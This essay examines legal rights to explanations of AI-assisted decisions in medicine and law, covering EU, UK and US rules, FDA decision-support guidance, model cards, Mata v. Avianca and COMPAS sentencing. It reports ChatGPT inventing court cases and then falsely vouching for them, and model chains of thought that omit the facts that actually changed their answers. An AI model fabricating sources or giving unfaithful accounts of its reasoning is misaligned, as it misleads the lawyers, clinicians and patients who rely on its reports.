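*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose AI system flags a nodule on a lung scan and gives it an 87% probability of being cancer. The patient asks why the probability is so high, but the radiologist has only the percentage and a heat map, and can't answer.

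Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. The human oversight meant to protect patients therefore also weakens their claim to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) leaves some room for a wider duty, because it requires information about the logic "at least" for solely automated decisions. But the ruling in CK's case concerned only such decisions.

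The SCHUFA ruling may help some patients. If a clinic's staff accept every priority score a system gives, a court could find that they draw strongly on the score and treat it as the real decision. It is hard to say how strongly clinicians rely on such software. In the experiments described earlier, they often followed wrong advice but also rejected a good deal of it. A doctor who examines the patient and sometimes disagrees with the software is unlike a lender that applies a cut-off, so the radiologist with the nodule would probably count as the decision-maker.

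A patient can still ask a hospital for the data it holds about them. By the Court's reasoning about CK's credit profile, this should include a score that a system generated, such as the 87%. The patient would then have the score without an explanation of how the system produced it.

That may be less of a loss for the patient with the nodule than it seems. Ankolekar recommends telling patients what the system suggests, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Apart from the suggestion itself, this is all justification and performance data. It would help the patient decide about a biopsy, but it wouldn't satisfy the Court in a case like CK's because it doesn't explain how the system used the person's data.

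### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that a human makes with an AI system's help. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, lets a person ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR still governs solely automated decisions.

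Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. Triage software suggests a low-priority category, and a nurse accepts it. The hospital would have to tell him that software suggested the category and that the nurse accepted it. It would also have to give the main elements of the decision, such as a normal pulse and a normal first heart tracing. The text doesn't clearly require the hospital to find out why the software suggested that category.

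If the nurse assessed the man and agreed with the software, this division is reasonable. The nurse can justify the decision, and the man can ask another clinician whether the justification holds. If the nurse accepted the category without assessing him, the main element of the decision was the software's output, and a list of normal readings compiled after he complained would misdescribe the decision. Article 86 therefore calls for a justification and a true statement of how much the humans relied on the machine. To provide these, a hospital needs records of what its staff did, but not access to the model's internals.

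The article covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the list. Several of its entries concern medicine or law:

- emergency patient triage, and the handling of emergency calls
- eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare
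- risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance
- some assessments by law enforcement of a person's risk of reoffending
- tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

A tool that a litigant's own lawyer uses isn't on the list, and neither is ordinary diagnosis. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk through Annex I instead, which lists the EU's laws on medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI medical devices need an outside body to assess them under those laws, and this makes them high-risk under the AI Act too. Their makers must meet the Act's requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, but patients don't gain a right under Article 86.

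Oddly, a patient could demand an explanation if a triage system sent them to the back of the queue, but not if a scan-reading system missed their cancer. Ankolekar writes that the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give explanations to those affected, and gives patients a legal basis for demanding transparency about AI in their care. That is true of triage but not of the radiologist's nodule detector, unless the hospital also uses it for a purpose on the Annex III list.

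### When does Article 86 take effect?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Most summaries give simple dates. For example, the Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the rules for systems listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, advises readers to check which date applies instead of assuming a blanket postponement.

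That advice is worth following for Article 86, because the amended text doesn't list the article among the postponed provisions. Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where it sets another date. The postponement to 2 December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the text means that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026.

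Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It concerns high-risk systems, and in the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, Article 6(2), is postponed to December 2027. That reason is open to dispute, because Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, which already exists. Article 111(2) provides a stronger reason. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed chapter applies, unless the systems' designs change significantly from that date. Every triage system now in use was on the market before December 2027, so a hospital using one seems to owe nothing under Article 86 today.

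The same exemption will limit the right afterwards. A private insurer could keep using a pricing system from 2026 without owing explanations under Article 86, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which should cover many courts and at least some public hospitals. Many private systems may lose the exemption sooner because developers update AI products often, but that depends on what counts as a significant change.

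The safest reading is that people can rely on Article 86 from 2 December 2027, at first mainly for new or substantially altered systems. The postponement to 2 August 2028 for medical devices doesn't affect this right, because Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I.

### Has Article 22 changed?

As of early December 2026, the proposed changes to the GDPR have not become law. This can be confusing because the European Commission proposed two "digital omnibus" laws in November 2025, and one of them passed in July. That one amends the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation and machinery. The GDPR changes are in the other, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists under its own procedure.

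According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, that proposal would rewrite Article 22, moving it away from its present form as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change and several others.

The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The right that CK won rests on Article 15, so if the final law alters Article 22, the effect on that right will depend on whether the new wording narrows the decisions to which Article 15(1)(h)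 refers.

### Britain

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions more freely, though tight restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording should stop an organisation from avoiding the rules by having an employee approve every decision unread.

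The organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. EU judgments made after 2020 don't bind British courts, so they may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it. A British insurer could therefore argue that a general description of its system is enough. The argument isn't strong, because British law, like EU law, is meant to let people contest decisions, and a false or vague account defeats that purpose.

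### Two American states

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Several states' privacy laws let people opt out of certain automated profiling but do not give them a right to reasons. Laws that took effect in Minnesota and California in 2025 go further, in different ways.

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act applies when a company profiles someone to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The person may question the result, learn why the profiling led to the decision and, where feasible, learn what they could have done to get a different one. They may also review the data and, if it was wrong, have the company correct it and reconsider the decision. These rights are close to what the Court of Justice required in CK's case, and unlike Article 22, they aren't limited to solely automated decisions. The law requires a process account, because an invented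 reason wouldn't explain why the profiling led to the decision. But the law exempts medical records protected by federal privacy law, so it has little effect on hospitals.

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, a health insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision. An insurer may use AI in its review only if the tool takes account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances and does not rely only on group data. California law separately requires the insurer to explain a refusal in writing, including the criteria or guidelines it used and the clinical reasons.

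In the physiotherapy example, a Californian insurer would owe the patient a clinician's justification but no account of the software. A clinician could still sign refusals in bulk and send out reasons that the software wrote, and the letter would look the same. But patients, unlike CK, can ask for an independent medical review, in which outside doctors look at the case afresh. Those doctors need the patient's records and the insurer's clinical reasons, not an explanation of why the software recommended a refusal, and they can overturn the decision if the reasons are bad. A justification protects people much better when someone independent can decide the case again on its merits. No outside expert could do this for CK, since there is no independent fact about whether a phone company should trust someone to pay €10 a month.

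### Who is owed what

The table covers only the rights of the person affected. The next two sections cover what a developer must tell clinicians and what rights a defendant has at sentencing.

| Person affected | What they can demand | What this calls for |
|---|---|---|
| In the EU, subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects (GDPR, Article 15) | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | A process account, short and in plain language |
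| In the EU, subject to a human decision based on a system listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage (AI Act, Article 86; in practice probably from December 2027) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A justification, plus a true statement of the system's role |
| In the EU, diagnosed by a doctor who used an AI medical device | Usually only their own data, including any score | Neither a process account nor a justification under these two laws |
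| In the UK, subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic involved | Notice, then a process account whose required detail is unsettled |
| In Minnesota, profiled for a decision with serious effects | The reason the profiling led to the decision and, where feasible, what would have changed it | A process account |
| In California, refused care by a health insurer as medically unnecessary | A clinician's decision, with the criteria used and the clinical reasons | A justification |

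## What must a clinical tool tell the clinician?

Most patients have no right to an account of how their doctor's software works, so they depend on what the doctor knows about it. US law gives developers a reason to keep doctors informed, because software that lets a clinician check the basis of its recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device. But it is unclear whether that basis must include a true account of how the software reached its output. A separate federal rule made health-record companies disclose how they built and tested their predictive tools, but its repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026. The EU will require similar disclosures, though not until August 2028 for medical devices.

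### The exemption from device regulation

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
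2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

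Chest X-ray classifiers and mammogram readers analyse images, so they are devices no matter how well they explain their results. The assistant that suggested DiGeorge syndrome might qualify for the exemption because the clinician typed in the baby's findings. It would not qualify if the clinician had uploaded the heart scan for it to read. The FDA draws a similar line between a single blood glucose result, which counts as medical information, and the stream of readings from a continuous monitor, which counts as a pattern.

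### What the FDA wants developers to disclose

To satisfy the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians the following information in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant
- the general method behind the recommendations, the data it relies on and the results of validation studies, including any groups for which performance is untested or variable
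- relevant facts about the individual patient, and any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

These are recommendations, and developers may use another approach if it also lets clinicians review the basis independently.

Most of the list is justification or performance data. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines. It identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and notes any missing information. Because the software works by matching patients to guidelines, this description both justifies the list of treatments and accurately explains how the software produced it. A language model could write the same description without having reached its answer that way.

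The FDA also describes a tool that fails the criterion. The tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and discloses its purpose, users, patient population and summary performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, for three reasons. The clinician can't tell which information the tool takes from the record. The developer gives too little detail about the validation data, such as whether they were independent of the development data and how they varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. And nothing helps the clinician understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

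That last reason goes beyond justification. Variables that *influenced* a recommendation are part of the process that produced it, so the FDA seems to want at least a short account of that process.

### Single answers and urgent decisions

The FDA prefers software that offers a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, because it thinks a list supports a clinician's judgement while a single specific output may replace it. When only one option is clinically appropriate, software that gives a single output is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if the software meets the other criteria.

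In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The newborn's case shows how hard this is to apply, since fetal alcohol syndrome can cause some of the same features as DiGeorge syndrome. The developer of a general assistant can't know in advance which questions will have only one reasonable answer, so the assistant would have to judge that. An overconfident model would leave out the alternatives when the clinician most needed to see them.

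A list is not necessarily safer, either. In the radiology trial, lists made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong first suggestion.

The FDA does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and are more likely to rely on it too heavily. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar data can qualify for the single-answer exception. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. The FDA would also regulate software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and raises an alarm, a description that seems to fit the Epic model.

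The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the 6 January version moved the limit on urgent decisions from the criterion about recommendations to the one about independent review. As a commentary in the National Law Review noted, some of the old wording stayed where it was, and the FDA describes the later version as a minor correction that deleted such a reference. The change made little practical difference. Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical", which matters a good deal to a developer whose tool might advise on an infection that worsens over a day or two.

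### Would a chain of thought be enough?

The FDA's guidance mentions AI techniques only once, as an example of a general method that a developer might disclose, and never mentions generative AI or language models. Developers of language-model assistants therefore have to work out for themselves whether written reasoning satisfies the independent-review criterion.

There is a reasonable case that a chain of thought tells the clinician enough. It is in plain language, concerns the individual patient and connects the findings to the conclusion. The FDA says that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software's logic "was applied for the patient", and a chain of thought appears to show this.

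A tool's explanation may not show what produced its answer. In the tests described earlier, models' explanations usually left out an edited clinical fact that had changed the answer. If an assistant takes a diagnosis from a referral letter and its explanation doesn't mention this, as in the gout example, the clinician might count the letter and the assistant as two independent opinions.

The clinician could still treat the text as a justification and check its medical claims. But reasoning without sources resembles another tool that the FDA says it would regulate, one that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The tool clearly identifies the patient information it uses, but the FDA objects that clinicians can't read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient, and that the tool leaves out considerations such as the drugs' warnings. A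 fluent paragraph recommending one antidepressant without sources would have the same gaps.

Sources, inputs and validation results meet the criterion better. With the newborn, the assistant could link to a guideline on DiGeorge syndrome, list the findings it received, note that no calcium level was available and report how it performed in tests on newborns. The clinician could check the guideline against the baby and order the missing test. The software can also log exactly which parts of the patient's record it passed to the model and which documents it retrieved. This log is an accurate but partial account of the process, and it doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. It would show that the referral letter was among the inputs, but not how much the letter influenced the output.

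To identify the key variables, the developer would need to run repeated deletion tests. If nobody has run them, the tool should report that the influence of each finding is unknown.

The word "basis" in the statute could mean either the evidence for a recommendation or the process that produced it. The statute's stated purpose supports the first meaning, because a doctor who can check the evidence has less need to rely on the recommendation. The FDA's phrase about influential variables supports the second. A sensible reading would require evidence in every case and accept a list of influences only if the developer had tested that list.

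The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to check whether their software meets the independent-review criterion. A useful test would include wrong recommendations. If clinicians accept as many of these with the supporting information as without it, the information isn't helping them review the recommendations independently. Several of the trials of written reasons suggest that a chain of thought could fail such a test.

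### The incentive to supply reasons

A tool that gives an answer and an accuracy figure but no other basis for the answer would probably be regulated as a medical device. This incentive is good insofar as it leads developers to provide sources and validation results, but it also gives them a reason to describe how the tool reached its answer, whether or not they can do so reliably.

Suppose two companies sell similar assistants, both with good sources. One tells clinicians that it doesn't know which findings influenced each answer. The other has its model write a list of "key factors" but has never tested whether those factors matter. On paper, the second company comes closer to what the FDA asks for, so the first, though more honest, is at greater risk of regulation. The FDA doesn't ask developers to show that stated influences are real, and it doesn't review exempt software as a device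 before it goes on sale.

The FDA could remove this incentive by asking developers to test any list of influences. It could also say that a tool may omit the list if clinicians can check the recommendation by other means. A system could then decline to explain its process and still qualify for the exemption.

When a tool is regulated as a device, the FDA can examine the evidence itself, so this isn't necessarily bad for patients. Device regulation suits a system that has strong trial results but whose individual outputs nobody can explain well, such as the Swedish mammogram reader. But the clinician may not see that evidence. The FDA recommends that exempt tools come with validation results for clinicians, yet most public summaries of authorised AI devices omit even basic accuracy figures, though product labels may contain more.

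### Tools for patients

Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers can't use the exemption, however much it discloses. A company's assistant may be exempt if it is intended to advise nurses about newborns, but the same assistant is a device if it is intended to advise parents.

There is a good reason for this difference, since the exemption assumes that the user can judge the basis of a recommendation, and in the skin study, lay people given written reasons became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. But the FDA doesn't say what a patient-facing tool should disclose. It refers developers to its existing policies on health software and says it will add examples to them as appropriate. Covington lists consumer tools and AI among the subjects the agency left out. The guidance also gives no advice about general-purpose chatbots, which many patients can consult about a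 diagnosis whether or not the developer intended that use.

### Model cards for health-record software

A second set of US rules covered predictive tools in health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for this software. The programme is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified products. In January 2024 ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that required developers to disclose information about any predictive tools they supplied with certified software.

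From January 2025, developers had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, as described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These attributes, often called a model card, covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, the rule would probably also cover language models that these developers supplied to support decisions.

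A model card describes a tool as a whole and doesn't explain any single output. A hospital can use it to judge whether the tool was tested on patients like its own, even when the tool doesn't explain its outputs.

In December 2025 ONC proposed dropping the requirement as part of HTI-5, a larger deregulatory rule that would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the change and answered ONC's four reasons for it in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026).

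- *Clinicians don't use the cards.* ONC said that most lack the time or technical background, and that no public evidence showed anyone had opened a single attribute. Bonta replied that hospitals had told his office they lacked insight into vendors' models. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, with over 150 responses from members, in which about 90% rated transparency as important.
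- *The expected benefits haven't appeared.* Bonta replied that if the cards were hard to use, ONC should improve them.
- *Other companies that make health AI don't have to comply.* Bonta objected to lowering the standard to match companies outside the programme.
- *Removal will encourage innovation.* Bonta answered that trusted, less biased tools would spread faster, and that ONC had ignored the extra work for hospitals.

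Neither side had good evidence about whether anyone used the model cards. ONC made its proposal less than a year after the requirement took effect, and a hospital committee that reads a card before buying a tool leaves no public record of it. But the survey doesn't show that anyone read the cards either, and its respondents can be expected to call transparency important because they belong to a coalition that promotes model cards.

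Bonta's strongest point is that federal anti-discrimination law still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs measuring race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics. Without the cards, hospitals must get this information from vendors some other way. In the state's inquiry, which began in 2022, many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased.

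A list of inputs wouldn't reveal every bias, though. The letter describes a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care using their health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. To detect this bias, a hospital would have had to know what the algorithm predicted as well as its inputs. A card can also be wrong. Bonta mentions a Texas settlement with a health AI company over false claims about its products, which is a reason to check developers' disclosures as well as require them.

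### What the final rule changed

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. The rule removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 intact, keeping many that ONC had planned to drop. ONC still removed the model cards as planned. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removed both the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage the tools' risks. A large majority of public comments had opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic.

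ONC's published rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), covers decision support among other certification criteria. It was published on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The sixtieth day, 27 December, is a Sunday, which is consistent with the date Nonalgorithmic gives for the end of the model cards, 28 December.

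ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but replies that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. This is persuasive because, unlike a nurse answering a sepsis alarm, someone deciding whether to buy one has time to compare its validation data with the hospital's patients.

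Nonalgorithmic also says that many tools in health-record software fall outside FDA device review, but it slightly overstates the case in calling the anti-discrimination rule the only federal minimum they now face. A tool that recommends diagnoses or treatments must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations to keep its exemption, so its developer still has a reason to disclose much of what was on the card. But the FDA's list of disclosures isn't binding, and the independent-review criterion probably doesn't affect tools that predict which patients will miss appointments, because they don't recommend diagnoses or treatments. The University of California, San Francisco found that one such tool led to more double-booking of disadvantaged patients.

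Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require details of training data, validation and monitoring when they buy a tool and again at every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

Hospitals can also record how often their own staff overrule a tool. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, a figure that a model card written before the pilot could not have included.

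### The European duty to inform hospitals

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its training data and its performance for particular groups. This is close to what HTI-1 required, and the information likewise goes to the hospital, which has to pass it on to its clinicians.

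Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a tool's instructions to describe, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output. It doesn't require a reason for each output. To interpret an 87% cancer probability for a lung nodule, a radiologist needs to know what the figure predicts and how often nodules with similar scores proved to be cancer, but not necessarily how the network calculated it. A heat map might help if the developer had tested it, but Article 13 doesn't require one.

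The European approach avoids the bad incentive in the American exemption. EU device regulation covers a diagnostic tool even if it gives reasons, so its developer gains no legal advantage from adding fluent but untested ones.

For AI medical devices, however, the 2026 amendments postponed Article 13 to 2 August 2028. The exemption for systems already on the market also applies to these devices. Until August 2028, EU device law still requires instructions for use, but hospitals that want the additional information required by Article 13 will have to negotiate for it, as American hospitals now must.

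## What is different when the output is a legal argument, a risk score or a judgment?

A lawyer usually doesn't need to know how an AI system reached a legal argument, because the argument rests on authorities that anyone can look up. A defendant whose sentence depends partly on a secret risk score can check much less. A judge's written reasons are part of the decision, so a court can't replace them with an accuracy figure, even a very good one.

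### ChatGPT vouches for its own cases

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for such claims. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline, and consulted ChatGPT. According to federal judge Castel's 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT first gave general statements about the law and no cases. When Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

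The invented cases had docket numbers and the names of real judges. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death, turns into a complaint about an overbooked flight and stops without a conclusion. Schwartz couldn't find the full decision, and neither could Avianca's lawyers, who told the court.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that the cases were real and he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May 2023 he implied that the answer had reassured him. In June he swore that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicions. So it is unclear whether ChatGPT's answer influenced anything he filed.

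The model's assurance was worthless as a check, because a model that can write a convincing court decision can just as easily write a convincing statement that the decision exists. A database search doesn't depend on the model, and it had already given Schwartz the right answer.

Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, but wrote that there is nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool. Lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate, whoever or whatever drafted them. Legal research is therefore the easiest case for a system that declines to explain its process, because the lawyer needs the authority and the relevant passage and can judge both without knowing how the system found them.

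The lawyer has to read the cited passage, because checking that a case exists isn't enough. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited some real decisions that had nothing to do with its argument, including *In re Rimstat*, which is about sanctions for misconduct by lawyers.

### Error rates of legal research tools

Specialist research tools search a collection of real legal documents before answering. This makes invented cases rarer, but it doesn't prevent mistakes like the one in *Rimstat*. Magesh and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Stanford, put about 200 questions to tools from the two largest American legal publishers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

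Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on 17%, but it failed to give a complete answer to more than 60% of the questions. GPT-4, without access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. In one wrong answer, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The older case exists and does contain that test, so a lawyer who confirmed both facts would also have had to check whether the case was still good law.

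The team ran these tests in 2024, and both publishers have changed their products since. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI reported that ChatGPT and three specialist tools scored between 74% and 78% overall on a set of US research questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. Neither big publisher's tool was included, and Vals scored answers differently, so the results don't show how much the tools in the Stanford test have improved. They do suggest that a research tool should be compared with a busy lawyer rather than a perfect one. Even so, the AI tools lost about a quarter of the marks, and one bad citation can lead to a fine.

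In a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), 127 law students did a set of legal tasks with a specialist tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster on most tasks. Students using o1-preview, which had no legal database, handed in more invented material, while those using the specialist tool handed in about as little as students working without AI.

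A lawyer can't tell what the tool left out by opening the citations. An American lawyer must tell the court about binding authority that goes against the client, even if the other side has missed it. If a tool reports that no such case exists, the lawyer needs to know which courts and years it searched and what terms it used. Software can log this, just as a clinical tool can log the documents it retrieved, and the log is more useful to the lawyer than a paragraph on how the model weighed the precedents.

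### A secret score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis couldn't check his risk scores the way a lawyer can check a doubtful citation. He pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, though he denied taking part in the shooting. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool discussed earlier, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores and gave him six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the tool's maker kept its method secret and he couldn't tell whether the scores were accurate.

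In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and could dispute the resulting scores. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. The court also required any report containing the scores to carry warnings:

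- the company doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores
- the scores describe groups of offenders and not individuals
- some studies suggest the tool may rate minority defendants as high-risk too often
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- its makers designed it for managing offenders and not for sentencing.

Checking the inputs can reveal typing errors but not faulty weights. If the tool gave far too much weight to an unstable address, Loomis could have confirmed that his address was recorded correctly without discovering the problem.

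The court also relied on the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. That statement is a process account, which the judge gave after a challenge and which no one could test. It may well have been true, but the earlier experiments on over-reliance make it unwise to assume that people can tell how much a machine's output has influenced them. The required warnings don't solve this problem. They amount to declining to explain without offering any performance data, so a judge who reads them learns that the score is doubtful but not how much to discount it.

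### What would validation have added?

A Wisconsin validation study would have given the judge a number in place of the words "high risk". It might have shown, for example, that 60 in 100 Wisconsin offenders with scores like Loomis's were arrested again within two years and 40 were not. It might also have shown that the score was no better than a short list of public rules, like the one that matched COMPAS's error rates in Florida.

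It would not have settled whether the tool was fair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, about 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The tool's developer answered that the scores were equally reliable for both groups, because Black and white defendants with high scores were rearrested at similar rates. Both were right about the data, and the table uses two invented groups of 1,000 people to show how this can happen.

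| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Share of high-risk people rearrested | 60% | 60% |
| Share of rearrested people who had a high-risk rating | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people *not* rearrested who had a high-risk rating | 40% | 17% |

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, yet someone in Group A who will never be rearrested is more than twice as likely to get one. This follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group who are rearrested, *v* the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, and *s* the share of rearrested people who had a high rating, then the false alarm rate is

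*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*.

When *p* differs between groups, an imperfect score can't have the same *v*, the same *s* and the same false alarm rate in both. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters, and no quantity of validation data will make that choice. A court that publishes the figures at least makes it possible to argue about it. (There is also the question of what *p* measures. Police may arrest people in one neighbourhood for things they ignore in another.)

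Accurate scores may not improve decisions. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges deciding on bail saw a risk score for some defendants, picked at random. The score came from a public formula, so secrecy wasn't an issue. Seeing it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judges' decisions. The researchers also estimated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made decisions worse.

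### Scores that nobody could recalculate

Houston's school district hired a company to estimate how much each teacher added to pupils' test results, and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. The company kept its code and formulas secret, even from the district. Teachers could see their scores but had no way to recalculate them. The district also told teachers that it wouldn't correct a mistake promptly, because changing one score meant rerunning the whole analysis and could alter everyone else's.

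In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' claim go to trial because, on these facts, they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The court didn't find that the district had broken the law. A few months later, the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores the teachers couldn't verify.

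The same court rejected the teachers' argument that the method was too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissal, holding that the Constitution lets a government use blunt tools. Its problem with the method was that nobody could check it. That would seem backwards to Alex John London, who would put tested accuracy first, but it makes sense for a teacher whose pupils' results went into the wrong file. Like Kyle Behm with the personality test, that teacher can't prove the mistake with an accuracy figure, and someone about to lose a job is entitled to look for the error.

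These teachers needed their scores checked more than they needed an explanation in words. An independent expert with the data and the code could have recalculated a score and found the error. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a repeated deletion test, which compares the model's outputs over several runs with and without the disputed fact.

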